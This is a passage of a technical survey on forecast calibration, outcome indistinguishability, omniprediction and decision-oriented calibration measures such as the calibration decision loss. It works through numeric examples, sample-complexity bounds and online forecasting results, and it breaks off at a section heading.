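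For one known utility function, this error is easy to measure, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases, not the number of classes. Finding the worst-off user in a rich class is again computationally infeasible, but finding the worst-off user in a short list is feasible. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) describes users who would suit such a list. Each user chooses between two actions based on the forecast probability of one set of outcomes given a larger set that contains it, such as the probability that a lesion is a melanoma given that it is malignant. The user takes one action if this probability exceeds a threshold and the other if not.

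When a class of users is too large to list, Hegazy and colleagues draw users from it at random and report how the errors are distributed among them. They tested an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels on 1,500 random utility functions from each of two families. In one family, the utility depended on how highly the classifier had ranked the correct label. In the other, each label had a fixed value. Vector scaling, a recalibration method that rescales each label's score separately, gave the lowest errors of any method in the first family and the highest of any recalibration method in the second. A provider that tested only one family could therefore choose the wrong method for customers in the other.

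## Outcome indistinguishability and forecasts that must beat a rival

The base-rate predictor satisfies both calibration and decision calibration because neither definition compares the predictor's user with rules that depend on the details of each case. In the worked example, one such rule is to act on the easy answers and check the rest, which reduces the loss from 1.00 to 0.65. The base-rate predictor can fail a definition that includes such rules among the rivals.

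The framework for these definitions comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which starts from the question of what a probability means for an event that happens only once. If a hospital records only a patient's age and the shape of a tumour, it can count how many similar patients survived for five years. If it also records the whole genome, no two patients are alike, so it has no similar patients to count. The true probabilities may even all be 0 or 1 without anyone being able to work them out. Dwork and colleagues therefore require only that observed outcomes cannot refute the forecasts.

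### Real and simulated outcomes

Take a random case and attach either its real outcome or one simulated from the forecast. A distinguisher is a test that receives the case and the outcome and either accepts or rejects. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability to within ε for a class of distinguishers if, for every distinguisher in the class,

|probability of accepting with the real outcome − probability of accepting with the simulated outcome| ≤ ε.

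Suppose a distinguisher accepts when the question is easy and the answer is right. With real outcomes, it accepts with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With outcomes simulated from the base-rate predictor, it accepts with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The base-rate predictor therefore fails for any ε smaller than the gap of 0.15. The true predictor passes because its simulated outcomes follow the same distribution as the real ones.

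But the base-rate predictor also passes if no distinguisher in the class can separate easy questions from hard ones. Dwork and colleagues give the extreme case where the outcome is certain for half of the population and impossible for the other half, and no efficient algorithm can predict who belongs to which half. A predictor that assigns everyone a probability of 1/2 then passes every efficient test. They consider this the best description that an observer with limited computing power could give, because that observer couldn't distinguish the outcomes from coin tosses.

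### What a distinguisher may look at

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the requirement, which differ in how much a distinguisher can learn about the predictor. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes and must not be able to tell which. In the table, s is the size of the largest distinguisher, measured as a logical circuit.

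| Level | What the board receives besides the files and outcomes | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | proportional to s/ε² |
| Sample access | the forecast for each patient in the files | proportional to s/ε² |
| Oracle access | forecasts for any q patients it asks about, real or invented | s times q to a power of order 1/ε² |
| Code access | the program itself | doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

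Passing without access is essentially the same as multiaccuracy, a condition from research on fairness between groups. A predictor is multiaccurate for a collection of groups if, within each group, the average forecast equals the frequency of the outcome. Suppose a distinguisher accepts when a case is in a given group and the outcome occurs. The gap between its two acceptance probabilities equals the group's share of all cases times the difference between the group's average forecast and the outcome's observed frequency in that group. For the distinguisher for easy questions, the gap is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15.

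Passing with sample access corresponds to multicalibration, which requires the predictor to be calibrated within every group. Suppose a predictor gives 1.0 to half of the easy answers and 0.8 to the other half, although 90% of each half are right. Its average forecast of 0.9 matches the share that are right, so it is multiaccurate for the group of easy questions, but it isn't multicalibrated. A board that saw the forecasts could check only the answers given 1.0 and find that some were wrong.

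A procedure much like the recalibration algorithm for decision calibration produces a predictor for any of the four levels. In each round it finds a distinguisher with a gap above ε and shifts the forecasts to reduce that gap. Given the base-rate predictor and the distinguisher above, it would raise the forecasts for easy questions. It takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, however complicated the true probabilities are.

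The predictor grows quickly at the oracle level because each new version has to include the latest distinguisher, which calls the previous version up to q times. Dwork and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. A distinguisher can use the predictor's answers on simple cases to check its answers on slightly harder ones, and repeat this for increasingly hard cases. To pass, the predictor may have to do almost as much work as computing the true outcomes, even though each distinguisher is fast. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used by courts, should at least be able to query the program, because records of past predictions support only weaker tests.

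### Distinguishers built from losses

None of these tests mentions a decision. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, connect them to decisions by building distinguishers from losses. They start with a family of losses, one for each possible user, and a class of rival rules. A rival looks at the case and chooses an action without using the forecast. For each loss and each rival, the distinguisher computes

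loss(outcome, rival's action) − loss(outcome, best response to the forecast),

which is the rival's excess loss over someone who trusts the predictor. Since the result is a number, one compares averages instead of acceptance probabilities. If the average is the same for real and simulated outcomes to within ε, for every loss and every rival, the predictor satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI.

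Two simpler requirements together imply loss OI:

- Decision OI: for every loss in the family, the simulated loss of the user's best response is close to its true loss.
- Hypothesis OI: for every loss and every rival, the simulated loss of the rival is close to its true loss.

Decision OI is the same as accurate loss estimation, described in the earlier sections. It is weaker than decision calibration because it covers each user's own best response but not other users'. Hypothesis OI is new here because it concerns rules that can use information beyond the forecast.

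If decision OI holds to within ε₁ and hypothesis OI to within ε₂, then for every loss and every rival,

true loss of the best response
≤ simulated loss of the best response + ε₁
≤ simulated loss of the rival + ε₁
≤ true loss of the rival + ε₁ + ε₂.

Decision OI gives the first inequality and hypothesis OI gives the last. The middle one holds, as it did for decision calibration, because the forecasts are the true probabilities of the simulated outcomes, so no decision rule can do better than the best response to them, even if it looks at the case.

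The conclusion is called omniprediction. An omnipredictor is a single predictor for which the best responses to its predictions do at least as well, up to a small error, as the best rival for each loss in the family, even though that rival may differ from loss to loss. Without an omnipredictor, a provider would normally have to train a separate model for each user's loss.

### How the base-rate predictor fails

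In the worked example, the rival rule is to act on the easy answers and check the rest. When outcomes are simulated from the base-rate predictor, 40% of the easy answers are wrong. Acting on them appears to lose 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and checking the others loses 1, for an average loss of 1.10. In reality only 10% of the easy answers are wrong, so the rival's average loss is 0.65.

| Predictor | Best response, simulated loss | Best response, true loss | Rival, simulated loss | Rival, true loss |
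|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| True | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Overconfident | 0.465 | 1.20 | 0.515 | 0.65 |

The base-rate predictor satisfies decision OI for this user because checking always incurs a loss of 1. It fails hypothesis OI by 0.45. Its forecasts imply that the rival's loss is 0.10 higher than the loss from checking everything, but the rival's actual loss is 0.35 lower. The overconfident predictor fails both requirements, and its larger error is in the estimate of its own user's loss.

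The size of the gap follows from a general formula. For any action, let D be the loss if the outcome occurs minus the loss if it does not. Gopalan and colleagues call this the discrete derivative of the loss, and it measures how much the outcome matters once someone has chosen the action. For any rule,

true loss − simulated loss = average of D(action) × (outcome − forecast).

In the example, D is 0 for checking and −3 for acting, because a right answer avoids a loss of 3. The rival acts on half of the answers. In that half, the frequency exceeds the forecast by 0.3, which gives 0.5 × (−3) × 0.3 = −0.45.

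With this formula, both requirements become conditions on the forecast errors. Hypothesis OI is multiaccuracy with each case weighted by D for the rival's action. Decision OI is a form of calibration with each case weighted by D for the best response, and ordinary calibration implies it. One can therefore construct an omnipredictor by removing certain correlations between the forecast errors and known functions of the case or the forecast.

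### The choice of rivals

The base-rate predictor fails only because the class contains a rival that identifies easy questions. If the class contained only "always act" and "always check", the base-rate predictor would estimate their losses correctly, at 1.20 and 1.00, and its user would do as well as the better of the two. It would therefore be an omnipredictor and satisfy loss OI, although it carries no information about individual cases.

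Between these extremes, a predictor may need to be only partly informative, because the definition requires it only to do as well as the best rival. Suppose the rival flags half of the questions as easy but is right about only 80% of them, so that 78% of the flagged answers and 42% of the others are correct. A predictor that assigns 78% to each flagged answer and 42% to each of the others is calibrated and estimates the rival's loss correctly. Its user acts on the flagged answers and checks the others, for a loss of 0.5 × 3 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.83. This matches the rival's loss but is well above the 0.65 that the true predictor would allow.

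Allowing every possible distinguisher to test the outcomes avoids the need to choose a class, but a predictor then passes only if it has learned the true probabilities. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) explains that the largest gap across these distinguishers equals the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities.

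Learning the true probabilities is usually impractical. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that the worst-off user's regret against unrestricted rivals is small only if the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities is small. They cite a classical result for true probabilities that vary smoothly with k features of the case: with n cases, this distance cannot in general shrink faster than n^(−1/(k+2)). At that rate, halving the distance with ten features takes about 4,000 times as much data. One of their motivating examples is a user who must decide whether to trust a language model's output or seek help, given an estimated probability that the output contains an error.

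A limited class saves data and also lets its designer choose which errors matter. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's detector that makes errors on 1% of images. Those errors might all involve leaves on the road or all involve parked vehicles. A distinguisher that accepts only when the road contains a large obstruction would expose a detector that errs on parked vehicles, even when there is too little data to reduce the overall error rate. They therefore argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest gap of 0.01 can be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

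A richer class requires more data. If the class is finite, the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers, so squaring that number only doubles the data. For infinite classes, Hu and colleagues show that the amount is determined by the fat-shattering dimension, a measure of how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary patterns. Computing time can grow much faster than the data, because the simplest way to find a test the forecasts fail is to try every distinguisher, which takes time proportional to their number.

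### Calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The original 2022 proof that omnipredictors exist showed that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that change at a bounded rate as the action changes. For many purposes, Gopalan and colleagues need only calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines calibration over all cases with multiaccuracy for the chosen class. It does not require calibration within each group.

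The main example is generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. A rival in this family outputs a score t, computed as a weighted sum of simple functions of the case. With the outcome y coded as 1 or 0, its loss has the form

g(t) − y × t,

where g is a convex function. Linear regression uses t²/2 for g, which gives half the squared error apart from a term that no action can change. Logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(t)). Whatever g is, the loss at y = 1 minus the loss at y = 0 equals −t, so D is just the rival's own score with its sign reversed.

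This greatly simplifies hypothesis OI, because forecast errors that are uncorrelated with each simple function are also uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those functions. The simulated loss of every rival is then correct for every choice of g. Adding calibration gives decision OI, so one predictor competes with the best linear model for all of these losses at once. When the correlations are only approximately zero, the error in a rival's estimated loss grows with the total size of its weights.

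The algorithm alternates between correcting the forecasts and recalibrating them. For each correction, it calls a learning subroutine to find a function that still correlates with the errors. Both steps bring the forecasts closer to the true probabilities, so neither undoes the other's overall progress. If the subroutine guarantees a correlation of at least σ, the number of calls is of order 1/σ², the same as for multiaccuracy alone. The best bound that Gopalan and colleagues had for multicalibration to within α was of order 1/(α²σ⁴). Ignoring constants, these bounds give 100 calls for calibrated multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration when α and σ are both 0.1. In preliminary experiments, their predictor matched or beat the best linear model fitted separately to each of several common losses.

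Calibrated multiaccuracy is also enough for every bounded loss when the rivals only sort cases into two groups. If a rival has two possible outputs, any function of its output is a weighted sum of the output and a constant, so D adds no new conditions to check. The rival that recognises easy questions is an example. A calibrated predictor with the correct average on the easy questions also has the correct average on the hard ones, so it satisfies loss OI for every user, whatever they lose by acting or checking.

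Multicalibration is harder to achieve but does not provide the same guarantee. For non-convex losses, it does not ensure omniprediction when the rivals can have many different outputs. Even for convex losses, it does not ensure loss OI. Gopalan and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor and a loss proportional to the fourth power of the error for which some rival's real and simulated excess losses differ by at least 4/9. Users of this predictor do as well as every rival, but would misjudge that rival's performance. Correcting this requires the predictor to be multiaccurate for functions derived from the loss and the rivals together, and these can be much harder to learn than the rivals themselves.

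### No regret without an accurate estimate

Omniprediction requires only that users do as well as the rivals, so users may still not know how much loss to expect from their decisions. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor's forecasts can be wrong even on average.

Their argument starts from any omnipredictor. If a second predictor's forecast lies between the first one's forecast and the true probability in every case, it is an omnipredictor too, because moving a forecast towards the truth cannot increase the expected loss. One can therefore correct only the forecasts that are too low and leave those that are too high, which makes the predictor better for users but leaves its average forecast wrong. They use a suitably hard class of cases to construct an omnipredictor whose average forecast is off by at least 0.25.

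The same step works in the worked example when the only rivals are "always act" and "always check". Correcting the base-rate predictor's forecast for easy answers to 0.9, while leaving hard ones at 0.6, raises the average forecast to 0.75, although only 60% of answers are right. No user does worse than before, because the forecast for hard answers is unchanged and the one for easy answers is now accurate. But a user who loses 2 by acting on a wrong answer and 1 by checking will act on every answer. This user expects an average loss of 0.50 but actually loses 0.80 on average.

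Loss OI rules this out if the class of rivals includes one that always takes a neutral action, meaning an action whose loss does not depend on the outcome. Casacuberta and colleagues make this mild assumption. Checking is neutral in the example, so the simulated loss of "always check" is correct for any predictor. Loss OI requires the estimated difference between that rival's loss and the user's to be correct, so the estimate of the user's loss must be correct too. Comparing the user with each of the other rivals then shows that the estimates of their losses are also correct. Loss OI is therefore equivalent to decision OI and hypothesis OI together, up to a factor of two in the error.

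A hospital that may never observe its patients' outcomes therefore has a reason to ask for loss OI instead of omniprediction.

### The cost in data

According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025), the early general procedure of Gopalan and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ cases for an error of ε, whereas minimising a single loss needs about 1/ε². The paper's own method needs nearly 1/ε² cases for a very broad family of losses that includes all bounded proper scoring rules, so serving all users with these losses at once takes little more data than serving one.

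The saving comes from replacing ordinary calibration with a weaker condition. Okoroafor and colleagues call it proper calibration and prove that it is equivalent to decision OI for all bounded losses. Forecast errors in opposite directions at neighbouring values can cancel under this condition, but not in the ECE. To achieve proper calibration, the researchers treat forecasting as a repeated game. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every calibration and multiaccuracy test and raises the weights of the tests that the forecasts are failing. It then randomises between two adjacent forecasts so that the expected weighted error is close to zero whichever outcome occurs.

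Gibbs and Tibshirani show that methods based on the stronger conditions unavoidably need more data. If ECE measures the calibration error, calibrated multiaccuracy needs at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 cases, even with a single function to test against. The two parts of the condition can conflict, since calibration is easier to check for a predictor with few values, but multiaccuracy may require forecasts that vary finely with the case. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the extra data requirement depends on the use of ECE, since Okoroafor and colleagues avoid that requirement with proper calibration.

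Multicalibration requires still more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, the requirement stays at 1/ε², because one can estimate the frequency separately for every combination of groups. Plain calibration also needs only 1/ε² cases, the number needed to estimate the base rate.

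| Goal | Cases needed for an error of ε | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, measured by ECE | at least 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| True probabilities with ten features | at least 1/ε¹² | 10²⁴ |

These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the class of rivals or groups, so they show only how fast the amount of data needed grows. That amount grows at the same rate for calibration and omniprediction, but omniprediction also needs more data as the class of rivals gets richer.

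Many of the most efficient methods produced randomised predictors, which can give two identical patients different forecasts. Fixing the random choices in advance can break calibration. Noarov and Roth (2026) give an example in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* with two equally common cases, one in which the outcome never occurs and one in which it always does. A predictor forecasts 1/3 for the first case with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For the second case, it forecasts 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome occurs in 1/3 of the cases forecast at 1/3 and 2/3 of those forecast at 2/3. But if each case must always receive the same one of these two forecasts, the ECE is at least 1/6.

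Noarov and Roth solve this by estimating an interval for the true probability of each case, which is narrow for cases that appear often in the data and wide for rare ones. They require the random forecast to stay close to this interval. Forecasts for frequent cases then have little randomness to remove, and setting each rare case's forecast to a single value changes the averages very little. Apart from logarithmic factors, their deterministic predictors need no more data than the best randomised ones for multicalibration, omniprediction and outcome indistinguishability with any finite class of tests.

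### Forecasting one case at a time

All of these requirements apply when the cases are independent draws from one fixed population. In a harder setting, the forecaster predicts one case after another, and an adversary may choose the cases and outcomes. The forecaster succeeds if the total regret after T rounds, divided by T, tends to zero as T grows.

In this setting, *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that no forecaster can do well for every user with a bounded proper loss, even against two simple linear rivals. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of T cases and a user whose expected regret is at least T/12. The proof uses losses that jump at a threshold, like those of users with two actions. An adversary repeatedly halves an interval in response to random outcomes. At the end, there is always a threshold for which one of the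 rivals made every decision correctly, and the forecaster couldn't have known that threshold in advance.

The result depends on having rivals whose forecasts vary with the case. If the rivals are all constant forecasts, total regret of order √T is possible for every bounded proper loss at once. The same rate is possible against rivals that vary with the case if the forecaster serves a finite list of users. For all mixable proper losses, a family that includes squared error and the logarithmic score, Liu and colleagues achieve regret of order T^(1/3) and prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

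Most of this work concerns yes-or-no outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to outcomes with many classes by reducing it to online learning problems. One of the few earlier results for many classes covered only losses that split into a separate term for each class.

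## Measuring what users lose by trusting a forecast

A provider with a slightly miscalibrated predictor may want to know how much its users could lose by trusting the forecasts. The ECE does not measure this, because it can be large even when a particular user loses nothing. Two newer measures for yes-or-no outcomes do. Each is the largest difference, across users, between the loss from best responding to the forecast and the loss under some alternative.

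*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares trusting the predictor with using the best single fixed forecast, which is the base rate. The U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user has for trusting the predictor instead of the base rate. Hu and Wu instead compare trusting the predictor with using the best post-processing of the same forecasts, and call their measure the calibration decision loss (CDL). A fixed forecast is one possible post-processing, so the U-calibration error is never larger than the CDL.

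In the worked example, the user who trusts the overconfident predictor has an average loss of 1.20, compared with 1.00 using the base rate and 0.65 using corrected forecasts. Trusting the predictor therefore adds 0.20 to the user's average loss relative to the base rate and 0.55 relative to corrected forecasts.

Doubling all of a user's losses would double these figures, so both measures need a common scale. Hu and Wu consider users whose losses lie between 0 and 1. The user's losses run from 0 to 3, so dividing by 3 gives a lower bound on the predictor's CDL of 0.55/3, or about 0.18. A wrong answer makes this user lose at least 1 whatever they do. Subtracting that unavoidable loss leaves 2 for acting and 0 for checking, without changing which action is better. The losses now run from 0 to 2, which raises the bound to 0.55/2, or 0.275. The worst-off user has a threshold just below 0.7 and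 so only just decides to act on the hard answers. For that user the figure is 2/7, or about 0.286, which is the predictor's CDL. The same user also has the most regret relative to the base rate, so the U-calibration error is 1/7, or about 0.143.

A predictor can have zero U-calibration error and still be miscalibrated. Hu and Wu describe forecasts of 3/4 on every rainy day and 1/4 on every dry day, with rain on half of the days. These forecasts serve every user at least as well as a constant forecast of 1/2, so their U-calibration error is zero. But consider a user who can guess "rain", guess "dry" or decline to guess, and who loses 1 for a wrong guess and slightly less than 1/4 for declining. If this user trusts the forecasts, guessing has an expected loss of 1/4, so the user declines every day, even though it always rains after a forecast of 3/4 and never after a forecast of 1/4. The avoidable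 loss is almost 1/4, and the CDL is 1/4.

Which measure to use therefore depends on what the user could do instead of trusting the forecasts. The U-calibration error is the relevant measure if the user's only alternative is to ignore them. The CDL matters to someone who could record outcomes and learn to correct the forecasts, because it is the most they could gain by doing so.

### Drawing a user's losses as a curve

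Both definitions refer to all possible users, whose losses and numbers of actions can be anything. A geometric argument makes this manageable.

Suppose the outcome occurs with frequency q in some group of cases. The expected loss of each action is q × (its loss if the outcome occurs) + (1 − q) × (its loss if not), which is a straight line in q. Let H(q) be the height of the lowest of these lines at q. This is the expected loss of a user who knows q and chooses the best action. H is concave because it is the minimum of a set of straight lines.

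Now suppose that the group's forecast is v. A user who trusts it takes the action whose line touches the curve at v, and suffers the height of that line at q. The avoidable loss is the gap between the line and the curve:

avoidable loss = H(v) + (slope of the line) × (q − v) − H(q).

A gap of this kind between a curve and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence. For the user who acts or checks, the line for acting is 3(1 − q) and the line for checking is 1, and they cross at q = 2/3. On the hard answers, the user acts because the forecast is 0.7. At the true frequency of 0.3, the line for acting has a height of 2.1 and the curve has a height of 1, so the gap is 1.1. On the easy answers, the user acts on a forecast of 0.99, and the line for acting is still the lower one at the true frequency of 0.9, so the gap is zero. The average over both halves is the 0.55 found above.

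Proper scoring rules give the same curves, because the loss of a user who best responds is a proper score, and any proper score is the loss of a user whose action is to state a probability. The score of a forecast v is the height of the tangent at v, read at q = 1 if the outcome occurs and at q = 0 if it does not. For squared error, H(q) is q(1 − q) and the gap is (v − q)². For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The CDL is therefore also the largest calibration term in any proper score that stays between 0 and 1.

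### Why it is enough to check thresholds

The curve for a user with two actions has two straight pieces that meet in a bend at the user's threshold. The corresponding scores are called V-shaped because the curve looks like a V when it plots gains instead of losses. The curve for a user with more actions has more bends, and the curve for squared error bends slightly everywhere. Any user's avoidable loss is then a weighted sum of the avoidable losses of two-action users, one for each bend, with more weight on sharper bends.

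This limits how much worse off a complicated user can be. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the slope of the curve stays between −1 and 1, so the bends together change the slope by at most 2. A two-action user who makes full use of the range has a bend between 1 and 2. Hu and Wu conclude that the CDL is at most twice the avoidable loss of the worst-off two-action user. In the example with forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4, the worst-off two-action user has an avoidable loss of 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the person who could also decline.

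Kleinberg and colleagues prove the same factor of two for U-calibration, where the largest regret among two-action users is called the V-calibration error. In both cases, one can search over a single threshold between 0 and 1 instead of over all users, and the result is off by a factor of at most two.

### How the loss compares with ECE

The CDL and the ECE always satisfy

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The lower bound comes from the user whose loss is squared error. This user's avoidable loss is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, which is at least the square of the average gap, or ECE². For the upper bound, consider a two-action user and a group with forecast v and frequency q. The user has an avoidable loss only if the threshold lies between v and q. That loss is the distance from q to the threshold times the size of the bend, so it is at most 2 × |v − q|. Averaging over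 the groups gives an upper bound of 2 × ECE. The overconfident predictor has an ECE of 0.245, so its CDL had to lie between 0.06 and 0.49.

Gopalan and Hu show with two examples that neither bound can be improved much. In one, the forecast is always 1/2 but the outcome occurs with probability 1/2 + ε. A user must guess whether the outcome will occur, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and guesses "no" when the forecast is 1/2. This user could gain 2ε on average by always guessing "yes". Every forecast leads the user to the worse guess, so the CDL is 2ε, twice the ECE.

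In the other example, the forecasts are spread evenly between ε and 1, and each is too high by exactly ε, so the ECE is again ε. For any user's threshold, only the forecasts less than ε above it lead to the wrong action. These make up at most ε/(1 − ε) of the total, and the avoidable loss on them averages at most ε, so the CDL is at most ε²/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the CDL is about 0.011, compared with 0.2 in the previous example. Errors spread over many forecast values do much less harm than errors concentrated near one threshold, even when the ECE is the same.

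### Forecasting against an adversary

The difference matters most in the online setting, where an adversary may choose the outcomes. The forecaster does not know the base rate in advance, so it cannot just forecast that rate every time. It also has to randomise, because an adversary who could predict its forecasts could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 1/2 and prevent it otherwise, which would keep both the ECE and the CDL large.

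Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomising forecaster can still become calibrated, with a total error, measured by ECE, of order T^(2/3) after T rounds. Gopalan and Hu's survey lists the best rates known in 2025. The table also includes the rate for U-calibration from Kleinberg and colleagues.

| Measure | Total error that a forecaster can achieve | Total error that no forecaster can beat |
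|---|---|---|
| ECE | slightly below T^(2/3) | T^0.54389 |
| CDL | √T × log T | √T |
| U-calibration | √T | √T |
| Smooth calibration | √T | T^(1/3) |

The rates leave out constants. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, T^0.54389 is about 1,800 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The logarithmic factor in the CDL rate is about 14, so CDL's advantage over ECE is certain only for very long runs.

Kleinberg and colleagues achieved the √T rate earlier, but only for regret against fixed forecasts. Their forecaster makes each user act as if they were running Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that shifts weight towards the actions that have done best so far. Hedge guarantees low regret only against fixed actions, so this approach does not extend to the CDL.

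Hu and Wu restrict the forecasts to about √T evenly spaced values, where T is the number of rounds. For each value, the algorithm keeps one weight for forecasts that have been too high and another for forecasts that have been too low. In each round it draws the forecast from a distribution that keeps the weighted error close to zero whichever outcome occurs. This keeps the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency to about 1/√n at a value used n times. Suppose 10,000 rounds use each of 100 values 100 times, with a gap of 0.1 at every value. The ECE is then 0.1. But a user who guesses the outcome has a threshold of 1/2, and only forecasts within 0.1 of it can lead this user to guess wrong, so the avoidable loss is at most about 0.02. With 100 million rounds and 10,000 values, the ECE would be 0.01 and the avoidable loss at most about 0.0002.

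Their bound holds for all users at once, however many actions each has. The bound for an earlier algorithm by Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi grows in proportion to the number of actions, so it doesn't help someone choosing from a continuous range, such as an amount to invest.

With K possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues achieve a total U-calibration error of order K√T, whereas existing algorithms for full calibration guarantee only T^(K/(K+1)). The guarantee is slightly weaker than for two outcomes, because it bounds each user's expected regret but not the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst off. The reduction to thresholds also fails. A forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error. With four or more outcomes, no family of scores with finitely many parameters can replace the V-shaped ones.

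### What a finite sample can show

A provider usually has a fixed predictor and a sample of its forecasts with their outcomes. Hu and Wu show how to compute the CDL of such a sample exactly with a linear program, in time polynomial in the number of distinct forecasts. However, the sample's CDL may differ greatly from the predictor's. If every forecast in the sample is different, the best post-processing maps each one to the outcome that happened to follow it. The sample then has a large CDL even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

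More data does not solve this problem. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reuses the argument that rules out tests of full calibration. A test may be unable to detect miscalibration until a forecast repeats, and a predictor can make any number of different forecasts between 0 and 1. So no finite sample is enough to estimate every predictor's CDL or ECE, even roughly.

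They solve this by limiting the alternatives to a chosen class of post-processings. They define the restricted CDL as the most that any user could gain from a post-processing in the class. The class must include the option of leaving the forecasts alone. If it contains a function, it must also contain the functions made by shifting that function's inputs or outputs up or down.

The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class is. A user with a threshold decides based only on which side of it the corrected forecast falls, so each post-processing amounts to a pattern of "act" and "do not act" over the possible forecasts. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the largest number of forecasts on which the class can produce every possible pattern. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d/ε² cases are enough to estimate the restricted CDL to within ε. At least on the order of √d cases are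 necessary, even for a test that only has to accept perfectly calibrated predictors and reject those with a restricted CDL above 1/8.

### Increasing corrections and smooth ones

Gopalan and colleagues show that the restricted CDL is easy to estimate for increasing (or monotone) corrections and impossible to estimate for 1-Lipschitz ones, although the two classes seem equally modest. An increasing correction may change the forecasts by any amount but never reverses their order. A 1-Lipschitz correction may reverse their order but never moves two forecasts further apart.

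With an increasing correction, a user can only act on all forecasts above some cut-off. This class cannot produce the pattern of acting on a low forecast but not on a higher one, so its VC dimension is 1. For two-action users, the test is simple:

1. Choose a threshold and compute the average loss of a user who acts whenever the forecast is above it.
2. Keep the user's losses the same, but try every other cut-off for acting.
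3. Record the largest reduction in loss, and repeat for a grid of thresholds.

For the overconfident predictor, the largest reduction occurs for the user with a threshold just below 0.7, who should move the cut-off above 0.7. The ideal correction changes 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.3, which preserves the order of the forecasts. The restricted CDL is therefore 0.286, the same as the unrestricted one.

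The two measures differ when a predictor ranks the answers wrongly. Suppose a predictor gives 0.7 to the easy answers and 0.8 to the hard ones. The user with a threshold of 2/3 again acts on everything and loses 1.20. Acting only on the easy answers would reduce the loss to 0.65, but no increasing correction can lead the user to do that. The best increasing correction merges the two forecasts into 0.6, which gives a loss of 1.00. The restricted measure therefore gives an avoidable loss of only 0.20, the same as the comparison with the base rate.

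Gopalan and colleagues also consider a broader class that would detect this mistake. It lets the user act on up to r separate intervals of forecasts, so even with r = 1 the user could act at 0.7 and check at 0.8. The data required grows only in proportion to r, and the running time in proportion to r².

Lipschitz corrections fail because of users with sharp thresholds. Suppose the forecasts are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. A correction can map each of them to either 0.495 or 0.505, in any pattern, without changing by more than 0.01 from one forecast to the next. A user with a threshold of 1/2 acts on one of these values and not on the other. A finer grid allows patterns of any length, so the VC dimension is infinite. Essentially the same lower bound holds for losses that curve everywhere, so excluding losses with straight pieces, such as those of two-action users, does not help.

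### Errors over an interval

An equivalent way to look at increasing corrections uses the forecast errors directly. The interval error is the largest value, over all intervals of forecasts, of

|average of (outcome − forecast), counting cases outside the interval as 0|.

Okoroafor and colleagues use the term proper calibration for keeping this error small, which is equivalent to decision OI. Raphael Rossellini and colleagues independently studied the same condition in 2025, calling it cutoff calibration, and proved that the CDL for increasing corrections is at most twice the interval error. Gopalan and colleagues showed that this CDL is also at least a constant times the square of the interval error. The square is necessary because the predictor whose evenly spread forecasts are all too high by ε has an interval error of ε but a CDL of only about ε².

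A small interval error thus approximately gives users both of the guarantees that calibration offers. Every user with bounded losses gets an accurate estimate of their average loss, and none could do much better with a rule that preserves the order of the forecasts. A provider can also check the interval error with a sample whose size depends only on the required precision. Opposite errors can cancel, so in the rain example with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, the interval error is 0.1 while the ECE is 0.2.

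### What common repairs achieve

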